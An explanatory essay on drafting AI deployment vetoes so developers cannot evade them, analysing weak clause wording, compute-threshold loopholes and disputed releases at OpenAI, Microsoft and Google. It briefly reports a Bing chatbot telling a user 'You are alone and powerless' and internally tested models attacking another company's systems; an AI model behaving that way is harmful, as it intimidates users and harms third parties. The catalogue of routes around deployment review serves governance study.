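# Anti-avoidance drafting for AI deployment vetoes

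## What a deployment veto is and how its wording can be avoided

A deployment veto is a power, held by a body other than management, to stop a developer from deploying an AI model. Deploying a model roughly means putting it to use, and the imprecision of the term causes a good deal of trouble. The holder may be a committee of the board of directors, a nonprofit parent, an investor with a contractual right of consent, or a regulator. At OpenAI, for example, a four-person board committee can halt the release of systems it finds unsafe, as O'Brien reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025).

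If management can name, divide or route a launch so that the veto's wording does not cover it, the veto fails without anyone overruling it, because the committee never votes. Anti-avoidance drafting is the attempt to word the veto so that this does not happen.

### Where a veto can sit and what sets it off

A drafter can put a veto in a company's charter, a board resolution, a contract or a statute. The charter, the company's founding document, is among the more durable options, since in most American corporations the directors cannot amend it without a shareholder vote. A board can pass a resolution more quickly, but it can usually repeal the resolution just as quickly. A contract gives the veto to an outsider, who can sue to enforce it and must consent to any change. A statute gives the veto to a public authority, and a company cannot amend a statute.

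The remaining place is the company safety policy, in which a developer sets out the dangerous capabilities it will test for and how it will respond if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed the twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Such a condition becomes a veto only if someone has the power to insist on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve policies and found that most had a reasonably defined procedure for go/no-go decisions, but that it was often unclear who made the final decision. The policy at G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, creates a governance board whose members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the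 general counsel. They are all managers, so the board is an internal control and not a veto in the sense used here. Companies can also rewrite their own policies, and Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

Wherever the veto sits, it depends on a trigger, the event that makes review compulsory under the veto's wording. If the trigger is narrow, even a strong power to refuse is worth little, because the committee sees only the cases that meet it. Management usually decides first whether the trigger has occurred, which is awkward because the veto restrains management.

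METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template, shows what a fuller trigger looks like. One of its tiers covers models that can complete, half the time, machine-learning projects that take an expert eight hours or more. Before the company uses such a model internally, a governance board and an outside organisation should approve a safety case, a structured argument that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration in AI capabilities. A separate condition applies before external deployment. The trigger specifies a kind of model and a kind of act, and it treats internal and external use separately because some risks arise before outsiders have access. A complete trigger must also specify whose act counts.

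### A weak clause and its five gaps

Here is an invented clause, and a deliberately weak one:

> The committee must approve the public release of each new frontier model.

Nothing about it looks careless. A director could read it and think the matter closed.

"Public" is the easiest word to get around. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. At the levels in between, the developer also chooses whether to gate access, admitting only selected people, or to open it to anyone. A private preview for ten thousand selected customers is gated, so management can plausibly say that it is not public. Gating may not keep others out, either. Solaiman points out that users can share screens and login details or, if they can download the model, pass on its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let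 anyone with enough hardware run it. If the company widens the preview a little each month, it may be hard to say in which month the model became public.

The word "release" can mean handing something over. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) object to people using "release" and "access" interchangeably. They use "release" for making a component such as the weights available, and "access" for whatever people need in order to use it. On that reading, a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests through an interface has arguably released nothing. The same goes for a partner that builds the model into its own app. Yet an interface can let far more people use a model than a download can. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large downloadable model from Meta, would cost at least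 200,000 dollars, whereas most popular models offer some free use through a chat window.

"Release" also leaves out internal use, which the primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats as access before external deployment. Whether a veto should cover internal use is a policy choice that a board could reasonably make either way, but the invented clause excludes internal use by accident.

If a veto applies to "each new" model, a developer can argue that its model is an old one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studied how nine companies that sell access to their models disclose later changes. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the system behind it changed across ten documented releases. DeepSeek published notes on those changes, and nothing suggests that it was trying to avoid review, but a committee that met only when a model had a new name would have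 met once. A developer can also change how a model behaves without changing its weights, by rewriting its standing instructions, loosening a filter or connecting a new tool.

The obvious fix is to add "or material change", but Abraham and Bucknall object that governance frameworks rarely tie such phrases to a clear threshold. They propose three kinds of trigger instead. A large enough shift in capability or in what the model refuses to do would require a full re-evaluation, measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter would require a logged disclosure. Only the first trigger seems serious enough to justify convening a committee. They concede that a developer could avoid even that one by tuning its model to the reference tests and letting it drift elsewhere.

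"Frontier model" has no fixed meaning. If a veto defines it as the developer's most capable model, the second most capable never needs approval, however dangerous it is. Some laws instead set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains how a developer could stay under it. The since-revoked US Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it (trains it further on additional data) with another 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but neither step exceeds the threshold alone, and the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

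Distillation is another way to stay under a training-compute threshold. A smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", and in experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best students matched ordinary models with 60 per cent less training computation. They caution that the experiments behind their estimates were not explicitly designed to measure such savings, so the figure may not carry over to the largest models. Management can also try to avoid the veto without any engineering by calling the system a research model, which leaves the committee to dispute the label.

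Finally, the clause doesn't specify who acts. If the developer licenses the model to a separate company and that company launches it, management can say that the developer released nothing and that the committee has no authority over the licensee. Even in ordinary commerce, a developer's decisions about its own service don't always determine whether its models are available elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock listed the model until 10 September, 143 days longer.

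### Avoidance and breach

Suppose management puts a new frontier model on its website for anyone to use without telling the committee. That plainly breaches the wording of the invented clause. Opening a private preview instead would be avoidance, because management would keep within the wording and the committee would have nothing to enforce. Stricter enforcement would deter the breach but would not affect the preview.

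Tax lawyers draw a similar line. Arnold (2019), in *Protecting the Tax Base of Developing Countries*, a United Nations handbook, describes evasion as deliberate non-payment or underpayment through fraud, non-disclosure or misrepresentation, and avoidance as the reduction of tax by legal means. He divides avoidance by whether the result fits the purpose of the law. The same division applies to vetoes. A developer that cancels a launch because its safeguards are not ready also escapes review, but this fits the veto's purpose and no committee should object. Avoidance also does not require bad faith. A product team may call a release a preview for ordinary reasons, and the committee will still miss it.

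The analogy with tax is limited because managers work for the company whose board wrote the clause. Taxpayers in most countries are entitled to arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but the board may fairly expect more of its managers than literal compliance. The analogy is closer where the veto is in a contract or a statute and the developer is dealing with an outsider.

### Four drafting responses

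A functional definition classifies an act by what it does, whatever it is called. The drafter can replace "public release" with "external access", defined as any arrangement that lets someone outside the developer use, copy or modify a model. A private preview, access through an interface and a partner's app would then all need approval. The drafter can likewise define "frontier model" by capability and extend the definition to derivative models, meaning those made from another model by copying, fine-tuning, distillation or combination with other software.

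Aggregation rules address splitting by treating several connected steps as one event when a trigger is assessed. For staged releases, such a rule can add up the users admitted or the capabilities switched on since the last review. Pistillo and Villalobos propose one for fine-tuning, which would count towards the threshold once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training computation, "in one instance or in the aggregate". Without "or in the aggregate", the developer in the example above could fine-tune in two rounds of 10 per cent each and exceed the threshold without either round counting.

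They derive the 15 per cent from a published scaling law, a formula relating computation to a model's prediction error. That error varies by about 1 per cent, so they look for a fall of 2 per cent before calling an improvement real. Under the formula, this takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the computation, or 14.4 per cent more, which they round up. They acknowledge that some methods improve performance sharply with 1 per cent or less extra computation, so a rule based on computation alone will let some important updates through.

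If a veto doesn't say whose acts it restricts, the drafter can fill that gap by covering affiliates and licensees. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, and the drafter can treat an affiliate's acts as the developer's own. A licensee is harder to cover because it never agreed to the committee's power, so the developer has to write the restriction into the licence before signing it.

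The fourth response is a general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR, a device from tax law. It denies effect to arrangements that satisfy a provision's words while defeating its purpose. In a veto, it would let the committee treat the trigger as having occurred. Applying such a rule requires a purpose to judge arrangements against, and the invented clause does not state one.

A specific anti-avoidance rule, by contrast, closes one identified way around a provision, as an aggregation rule prevents splitting. Arnold considers such rules necessary in any tax system. They give certainty and, if drafted narrowly, don't affect ordinary business. But that certainty also gives advisers what he calls a "roadmap" for designing new schemes, so the government has to keep adding rules to stop them. Several countries have adopted a GAAR for that reason. Arnold thinks each country should judge for itself whether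 it needs one, and that it should be a last resort. Because no rule helps against a scheme the authorities never hear about, he wants the duty to disclose to be wider than the GAAR itself. For the same reason, a committee with a veto over deployments needs notice of more launches than it will review.

Broad anti-avoidance wording brings over-inclusion and uncertainty. A rule is over-inclusive when it captures acts that its purpose gives no reason to capture. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on a single hosting site, and fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A clause that sent every derivative model to a committee of four would overwhelm it, and might delay an update whose only purpose was to make a model safer. Uncertainty causes problems before a request reaches the committee,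 because a product manager who cannot tell whether a change needs approval will either ask every time or stop asking. Arnold warns that anti-avoidance doctrines without objective criteria can become "smell" tests, which vary with the judge and may deter legitimate transactions. The IMF, in a technical note on tax law, likewise holds that a general anti-avoidance rule should not interfere with ordinary commerce, and accepts that where to draw the line is a matter of degree.

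## Disputed releases at OpenAI and Google, 2022 to 2025

Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google made four releases whose safety obligations depended heavily on how they were described. Two raised the question of whether a model had to go before a safety board, and the other two whether and when the company had to publish a safety document.

### The India test

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor and the main licensee of its models, ran a joint body called the Deployment Safety Board. In a submission to the British government for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had together set capability thresholds. Models that met a threshold needed review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment", which included trying to discover what they could do. The companies set up these processes in 2021 and had applied them to several models,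 including GPT-4.

That statement is fairly detailed, but Microsoft made it a year after the India test, and the rule may have been worded differently in 2022. Other descriptions of the rule vary. A New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald in June 2024 said the board was supposed to review new models for major risks before they were released publicly. OpenAI said the board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) quoted those words in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They asked what the threshold was and requested a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule a veto. Without the answers, it is hard to say whether the board could veto a deployment or only gave advice that managers usually took.

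In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a chatbot in a version of its Bing search engine with users in India. On 23 November 2022 a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that an AI chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* pointed out the following February. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it answered that no one would listen and added "You are alone and powerless" (Fortune, 2023). By February 2023 Microsoft had launched the new Bing to a wider group, and other users were describing much the same behaviour. Gupta's complaint does not identify the model behind the chatbot, so it does not by itself show that GPT-4 was running in India.

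Microsoft's account of the test changed. In 2023 it described the Indian trials as tests of a chat feature based on earlier models, Semafor reported. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed the test had used a then-unreleased version of GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this and said that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He also said that a predecessor of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release in early 2023.

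Warren and Trahan wrote in a letter on 8 August 2024 that Microsoft had reversed its denial after the whistleblower's report and press scrutiny. The letter shows that the admission came well over a year before The New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026, although Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* dates the admission to after that investigation.

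While the denial stood, the board appeared to have nothing to review, because no definition of "deployment", however broad, would cover a version of Bing that contained no OpenAI model. A drafter can address this by requiring notice. If Microsoft had owed the board a notice each time it gave users access to an OpenAI model, the board could have compared Shaw's statement with the notices, and a missing notice would itself have been a breach.

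The New Yorker investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on more than a hundred interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam Online's summary, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the investigation on how OpenAI's directors found out. Altman had briefed them for hours without mentioning India. As one director, Tasha McCauley, was leaving, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, recalled that the episode "just was kind of completely ignored".

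The test came up again in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, cited it as an example of the company's shift from research towards products, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). She testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it. Campbell did not think the model posed a large risk. That is easy to accept with hindsight, and it makes the dispute largely one of procedure, since the board might well have approved the deployment if it had been asked in time.

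Whether this was a breach or an avoidance depends on which version of the rule applied. Under the wording that Microsoft gave in 2023, the employee who spoke to McCauley was right to call it a breach. Building a developer's model into a search engine and letting people use it is downstream deployment on any ordinary reading, and the phrase makes no exception for tests. If the rule covered only public release, Microsoft could have argued that an unannounced trial in one country was not public, and the test would then have been an avoidance. Microsoft disputed the facts and does not seem to have made this argument in public.

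Accounts also differ on who was responsible. In an earlier post, *OpenAI #12*, thezvi summarised reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal and wrote that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI advised against it. If Altman permitted the test, OpenAI failed to follow its own procedure, whereas if Microsoft ignored OpenAI's advice, the weakness was in the licence.

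A rule that required approval before "anyone outside the two companies uses a model, or any earlier version of it, including in a test" would have settled whether the Indian trial needed review. Without the words "earlier version", Microsoft could have said truthfully that the model in India was not the GPT-4 it later released, because developers keep training a model until shortly before launch. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the chatbot out more widely. The rule would therefore also have needed a consequence, such as automatically suspending the wider launch until the board had voted.

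*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting, describes a smaller incident from the same winter. Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. The incident suggests that the joint board reviewed changes to a model as well as new models, which is a point in favour of the rule. Another weakness, however, was that the directors learned of the joint board's decisions through the chief executive. If the joint board had sent them its approvals in writing, Toner would not have had to find out for herself.

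### The legal department's supposed exemption

In a video deposition played at the same trial on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described a release that did go through review. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided the new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "No". Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel in 2021. She testified that what Kwon said and what Altman said "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

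Peters does not name the model, but Hagey's reporting identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, according to thezvi's summary. GPT-4 Turbo was a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI opened to paying developers as a preview in November 2023. The day after Murati's deposition, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave a different account of the model in court. According to the Piedmont Exedra, he contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none.

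Molo's version conflicts with Murati's on whether the review took place, and hers is the better evidence. She testified under oath about something she had arranged herself, while Molo was asking an expert witness, David Schizer, what would follow from assumed facts. Some doubt remains, because thezvi also refers to a "decision not to go through the safety board". Perhaps Altman meant to skip the review and Murati overrode him, which would fit everything except Molo's version.

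There is more support for Murati's claim about what the lawyers said. Hagey also reported that the head lawyer denied having given the exemption. However, thezvi infers that Murati was a key source for Hagey's article, so the article and the deposition may rest on one person's account. Murati now runs a rival company, which gives her a conflict of interest. But The Standard reported that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they removed him.

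On 12 May, Altman disagreed with testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Musk's lawyers cited Murati's testimony while cross-examining him, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Neither report records a specific answer from Altman about the legal department or the safety board.

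Had the lawyers exempted GPT-4 Turbo from board review, their advice would have been plausible. The board had already reviewed GPT-4, and a lawyer could have read "first release" as excluding an improved version of a model already on sale. The new name and changed behaviour could also have supported the opposite reading. thezvi thought that skipping the board was "not crazy" in this case, but objected to the false report of what the lawyers had said. A definition that expressly covered derivative models would have removed this doubt, but no definition can anticipate every product, so somebody has to decide the doubtful cases.

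If the rule doesn't say who decides, management decides by default. OpenAI seems to have relied on its legal department, which has more expertise than management but not much more independence, since the lawyers work for the company that wants to launch. Their advice can also change as people pass it on. Murati heard of the supposed exemption from the person who had the most reason to want the launch, and she found the discrepancy only because she asked.

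The alternative is to let the safety board decide whether its own review applies. In many legal systems, arbitrators can similarly rule on whether a dispute falls within their authority, subject to later review by a court. A veto clause might read: "A model requires review unless the board has confirmed in writing, before release, that it does not." The general counsel could still give an opinion, but would send it directly to the board, and no one could rely on an oral summary of it. Altman's statement to Murati would then have had no effect, whether it was a lie, a misunderstanding or an accurate report.

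Under such a clause, the board would hear about many routine changes, and a product team might wait days for a confirmation that takes two minutes to write. A deadline would help. For a deployment veto, it is safer for an unconfirmed exemption to lapse at the deadline than to take effect, because otherwise a board that is busy or short of members would lose its power by default. The company can also publish a list of changes that never need confirmation, such as corrections to the interface, if the board approves the list.

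In 2024, Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI what circumstances, if any, would allow a product to bypass safety review. A clause of this kind would have answered their question. OpenAI had no such clause, and GPT-4 Turbo went to the board because one executive was cautious. Schizer, answering a hypothetical from Molo, said that a nonprofit's directors could not accept a false claim of exemption even if the model turned out to be safe. OpenAI later gave a committee of its directors the power to halt releases, but that change alone does not settle who decides when the power applies.

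### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 concerned commitments to publish safety information, which gave nobody the power to veto either release. They are still useful to a drafter because each company's label for its model was at least defensible, yet it determined what information the public received and when.

In July 2023 Google joined other developers in making voluntary commitments to the White House, which included publishing reports on the capabilities, limits and safety testing of significant new models they released to the public. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which companies agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deployment and to be open about how they did so. Neither document specified how many days a company had to publish a report.

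On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it labelled "experimental" and described as its most intelligent model. Paying subscribers and developers had access first, and within days Google opened the model to free users of its app. Google did not publish a model card, a document summarising a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, until mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

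Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on the Gemini models, said the card was delayed because the release was experimental, meaning that Google had put the model out in a limited way to collect feedback before a full launch. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published the card two months before general availability in June, so it was early by the company's own measure, but critics counted from the March release and considered it three weeks late.

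In an August 2025 open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

The label was probably accurate, since Google was still changing the model and did want feedback. "Limited" is harder to defend once anyone with a free account could use it. In Solaiman's terms, Google had removed most of the access restrictions within a week. Google's view that the model was unfinished would hardly have deterred someone who wanted to misuse it in April, and people deciding whether to trust it needed the model card then rather than in June.

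Requiring a model card "no later than the day on which the developer first offers the model to members of the public, under any label" would have fixed the date. The company could still have run a small closed trial without a card. If an experimental model changes quickly, a short, dated card can describe the version on offer, and a later card can replace it. A developer might fairly object to a long report, which could not stay correct as the model changed.

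The same label would do more damage in a deployment veto. If a committee's veto had applied only from general availability, it would have begun in June, nearly three months after the public first had access. Refusing approval then would have meant withdrawing a product people were already using, which is much harder to vote for than postponing a launch.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, in full, mini and nano versions, as *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* mentions. Developers could build their own products with it through an API. OpenAI usually published a system card, its equivalent of Google's model card, with a major model, but it issued none for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would therefore not have a separate card.

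OpenAI gave a fuller defence in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, who led work on safety systems there, said that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3, a reasoning model released two days after it. He also said that it did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-4o, on the company's standard safety tests. OpenAI also began publishing safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1, on a web page. The dispute was therefore over a missing document and a delay of some weeks, and there is no sign that OpenAI skipped testing the model.

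Whether OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 fell outside its commitments depends partly on the date used for comparison. The White House commitments, which OpenAI had also signed, covered only models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 as one example of what was then on the market. If "current" means the day of signing in July 2023, GPT-4.1 was plainly covered, because it was stronger than GPT-4. If it means the day of each release, OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.1 was not covered because stronger models already existed. I think most lawyers would find the second reading more natural, but the named examples give some support to the first.

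As the best models improve, a rule that covers only frontier models exempts systems that it would have covered a year before. A developer can even take a model out of scope by releasing a stronger one first. A fixed standard, such as "at least as capable as GPT-4 on the following tests", avoids this problem but eventually covers cheap, ordinary models.

A publication commitment may work better if it drops "frontier" from the trigger and varies the length of the document. The rule could require a card for every model that a developer offers to outsiders, but let the card cover only what has changed when the model resembles one already documented. Heidecke's comparison with GPT-4o would have been a reasonable first draft of such a card. This solution is harder to apply to a veto, because a committee cannot shorten a vote as a developer can shorten a card. But if the committee receives notice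 of every launch, it can treat the developer's view of what counts as frontier as only a recommendation.

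## The OpenAI Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases

OpenAI's directors formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and Altman left it later that year. Much more is public about this committee than about the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, and outsiders have had to guess at that board's powers. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers part of their terms for letting OpenAI reorganise, and a drafter can test much of the wording.

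The reorganisation turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which may earn profits for shareholders but must also pursue a public purpose stated in its charter. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors through special Class N shares. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in return for the state's agreement not to object. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, so OpenAI cannot drop these promises as easily as a company can rewrite its own safety policy. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments and describes the committee's scope and power to halt releases in nearly the same words.

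### What the memorandum covers

Paragraph 11 of the memorandum lets the committee require "mitigation measures", up to "halting the release of models or AI systems". The words "or AI systems" fix a weakness in the invented clause, which applied only to a new model. If OpenAI connects an old model to new tools and sells the result as an agent, it has released a new system, however it describes the model.

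The committee can do this even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". This may be the best anti-avoidance drafting in the document, because OpenAI sets the thresholds in its own policy and could weaken a veto that depended on them by raising one. The committee can also respond to dangers for which no threshold exists. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it, told O'Brien that its concerns include the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. By contrast, the critical thresholds in OpenAI's policy concern biological and chemical research, cyber operations and AI research, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the reorganisation.

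Paragraph 9 has the committee oversee how "the Corporation and its controlled affiliates" handle safety and security in "model development and deployment". The nonprofit's board wrote those words in a September 2024 resolution, so "the Corporation" is presumably the nonprofit. Without "controlled affiliates", the committee would oversee only that grant-making body and not the separate company that launches the products. The phrase also prevents OpenAI from escaping review by moving a launch to a new subsidiary. "Development" extends the committee's oversight to training and testing, which an ordinary reader would not call release.

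Under the same paragraph, a contract between the nonprofit and the company will give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This goes further than a power to halt a launch, which has no effect unless the committee uses it. If the company needs approval before it acts, it cannot launch while the committee is silent.

Paragraph 8 requires the company's charter to make its directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The duty extends to decisions by members of the committee "or any successor committee thereto". The nonprofit's board therefore could not release anyone from the duty by dissolving the committee and creating another under a new name.

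Under paragraph 7 of the memorandum, the company needs the nonprofit's prior written approval as a shareholder for six kinds of act, including changing the mission and selling material assets. The six also include changes to the charter or bylaws, "including by way of merger or otherwise", that would disproportionately harm the nonprofit as holder of the Class N shares. The reference to mergers matters because a merger can replace a charter without a formal amendment.

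Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes, including a change of control, a change to the company's mission and a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights. Under paragraph 20, a notice that lacks the required information is "not deemed filed", so OpenAI cannot start the 21-day period with a vague letter. A deployment veto that sets a deadline for the committee's answer could use the same rule.

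### What the memorandum leaves open

The public text does not define "release". Paragraph 9 uses "deployment" and paragraph 11 uses "release", and lawyers often assume that different words in one document have different meanings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, applies "deployment" to internal use too, and treats research, internal deployment and external deployment separately. The committee might therefore oversee a model that only staff use but have no power to halt its use.

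"Mitigation measures" is broader and could include suspending a test or restricting staff access. OpenAI could answer that paragraph 11 allows measures only "up to and including" a halted release, and that stopping a training run would be more drastic. The approval right might fill the gap, since it covers development as well as deployment, but its exact terms are in the contract. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes how models that OpenAI was testing internally attacked another company's systems in July 2026, so the harm came from testing rather than a release. A drafter who wants the committee to be able to stop such a test should give it that power explicitly.

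The memorandum does not define "safety and security" either. Paragraph 8 says that the issues include the committee's own actions and decisions. This settles what directors may consider once the committee is involved, but not what management must bring to it. Launching a much more capable model would surely qualify, but it is less clear whether a wider preview, a new licence or a sale to the military would. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon, and suggested that OpenAI could clarify the scope of the approval right by publishing the relevant clauses. The memorandum also does not say who decides whether a matter concerns safety and security, the problem that arose over GPT-4 Turbo.

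The word "controlled" excludes licensees such as Microsoft, which OpenAI does not control, so the phrase would not cover a repeat of Microsoft's India test. The committee could still forbid OpenAI to give Microsoft a new model, because that would be OpenAI's own act. Once Microsoft had the model, the committee's power to stop a launch would depend on the licence.

The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but the memorandum does not describe that practice. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee "performs oversight of major model releases". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which contains its risk thresholds, lets the company's leadership approve or reject an internal advisory group's recommendations and says that the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". Neither document mentions approval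 by the committee.

A lawyer for the company could argue from this that the committee has a say only over major releases. It would be harder to argue that the committee has no approval right, since the memorandum provides for one. Anyone trying to prove a broader practice would need the committee's records, and Kolter has described its proceedings as confidential. A safer draft would list the acts that need approval and not refer to past practice. A company that wants to preserve its existing arrangements can attach a written description of them.

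The memorandum defines "SSC" as the existing committee and mentions successors only in paragraph 8. Paragraphs 9 and 11 give powers to the "SSC", so on a literal reading a replacement committee would not inherit the power to halt releases. A court might well reject that reading as absurd, but including successors in the definition would have avoided the argument.

Paragraph 11 requires "advance notice" of material changes to the committee's powers, but not the attorney general's consent. The 21-day notice period does not cover these changes, so the notice could be as short as a day. Because the paragraph also says that the committee "will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, the nonprofit's board probably could not abolish that authority by giving notice. It might, however, be able to narrow the committee's other powers, such as its review of development.

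### How the committee has used its power

In November 2025 Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one.

Kolter gave more detail under oath at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", as Not For Private Gain quotes from the transcript. On many other occasions, he said, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. He said the committee had met no pushback.

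This is decent evidence that the committee does more than receive reports. The reference to a final review suggests that OpenAI brings at least some models to it before launch, and requests for data could delay a launch only if the company waited for the answers. A committee may prefer to ask questions because it can gain time without declaring a product unsafe. But informal delays leave little record, and they work only while management chooses to wait. A veto clause can make the delay binding by starting the review period only once the committee has the information it requested.

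Kolter used the word "requested", while paragraph 11 uses "require". If OpenAI has always agreed, the difference has had no practical effect so far, and nobody outside the company knows what would happen if it refused. Kolter also did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. Some or all of the delays may have happened before October 2025, in which case they would not be evidence about the new contract.

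OpenAI has since held back another model, but the committee's part in that decision is unclear. In September 2026 the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns that its researchers had raised, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". If managers made the decision, the delay showed that the company was cautious, but the committee did not use its veto.

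The committee can only ask about what it knows. Paragraph 10 entitles its chair to attend the company's board meetings and to receive the information its directors receive, including any further information about safety. This right is useful, but it covers only what management tells those directors. An observer at the briefing that left out the India test would not have learned about it, so a committee also needs notices directly from the staff who run launches and tests.

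### Internal use in OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has published two safety policies, which differ in how far they cover models before release. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, has two levels of dangerous capability. According to OpenAI's announcement of the update, "High" means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could open unprecedented new ones. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". This second requirement is hard to avoid by renaming or postponing a launch, because it does not depend on a launch. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework also applies to models that OpenAI deploys internally.

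In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires and as a public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Not For Private Gain coalition cites the framework's second page to show that it applies largely to models deployed externally. The coalition also found that the framework omits the older policy's commitment to stop further development when a model reaches the Critical level. The framework's only statement about outside help with evaluations is that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

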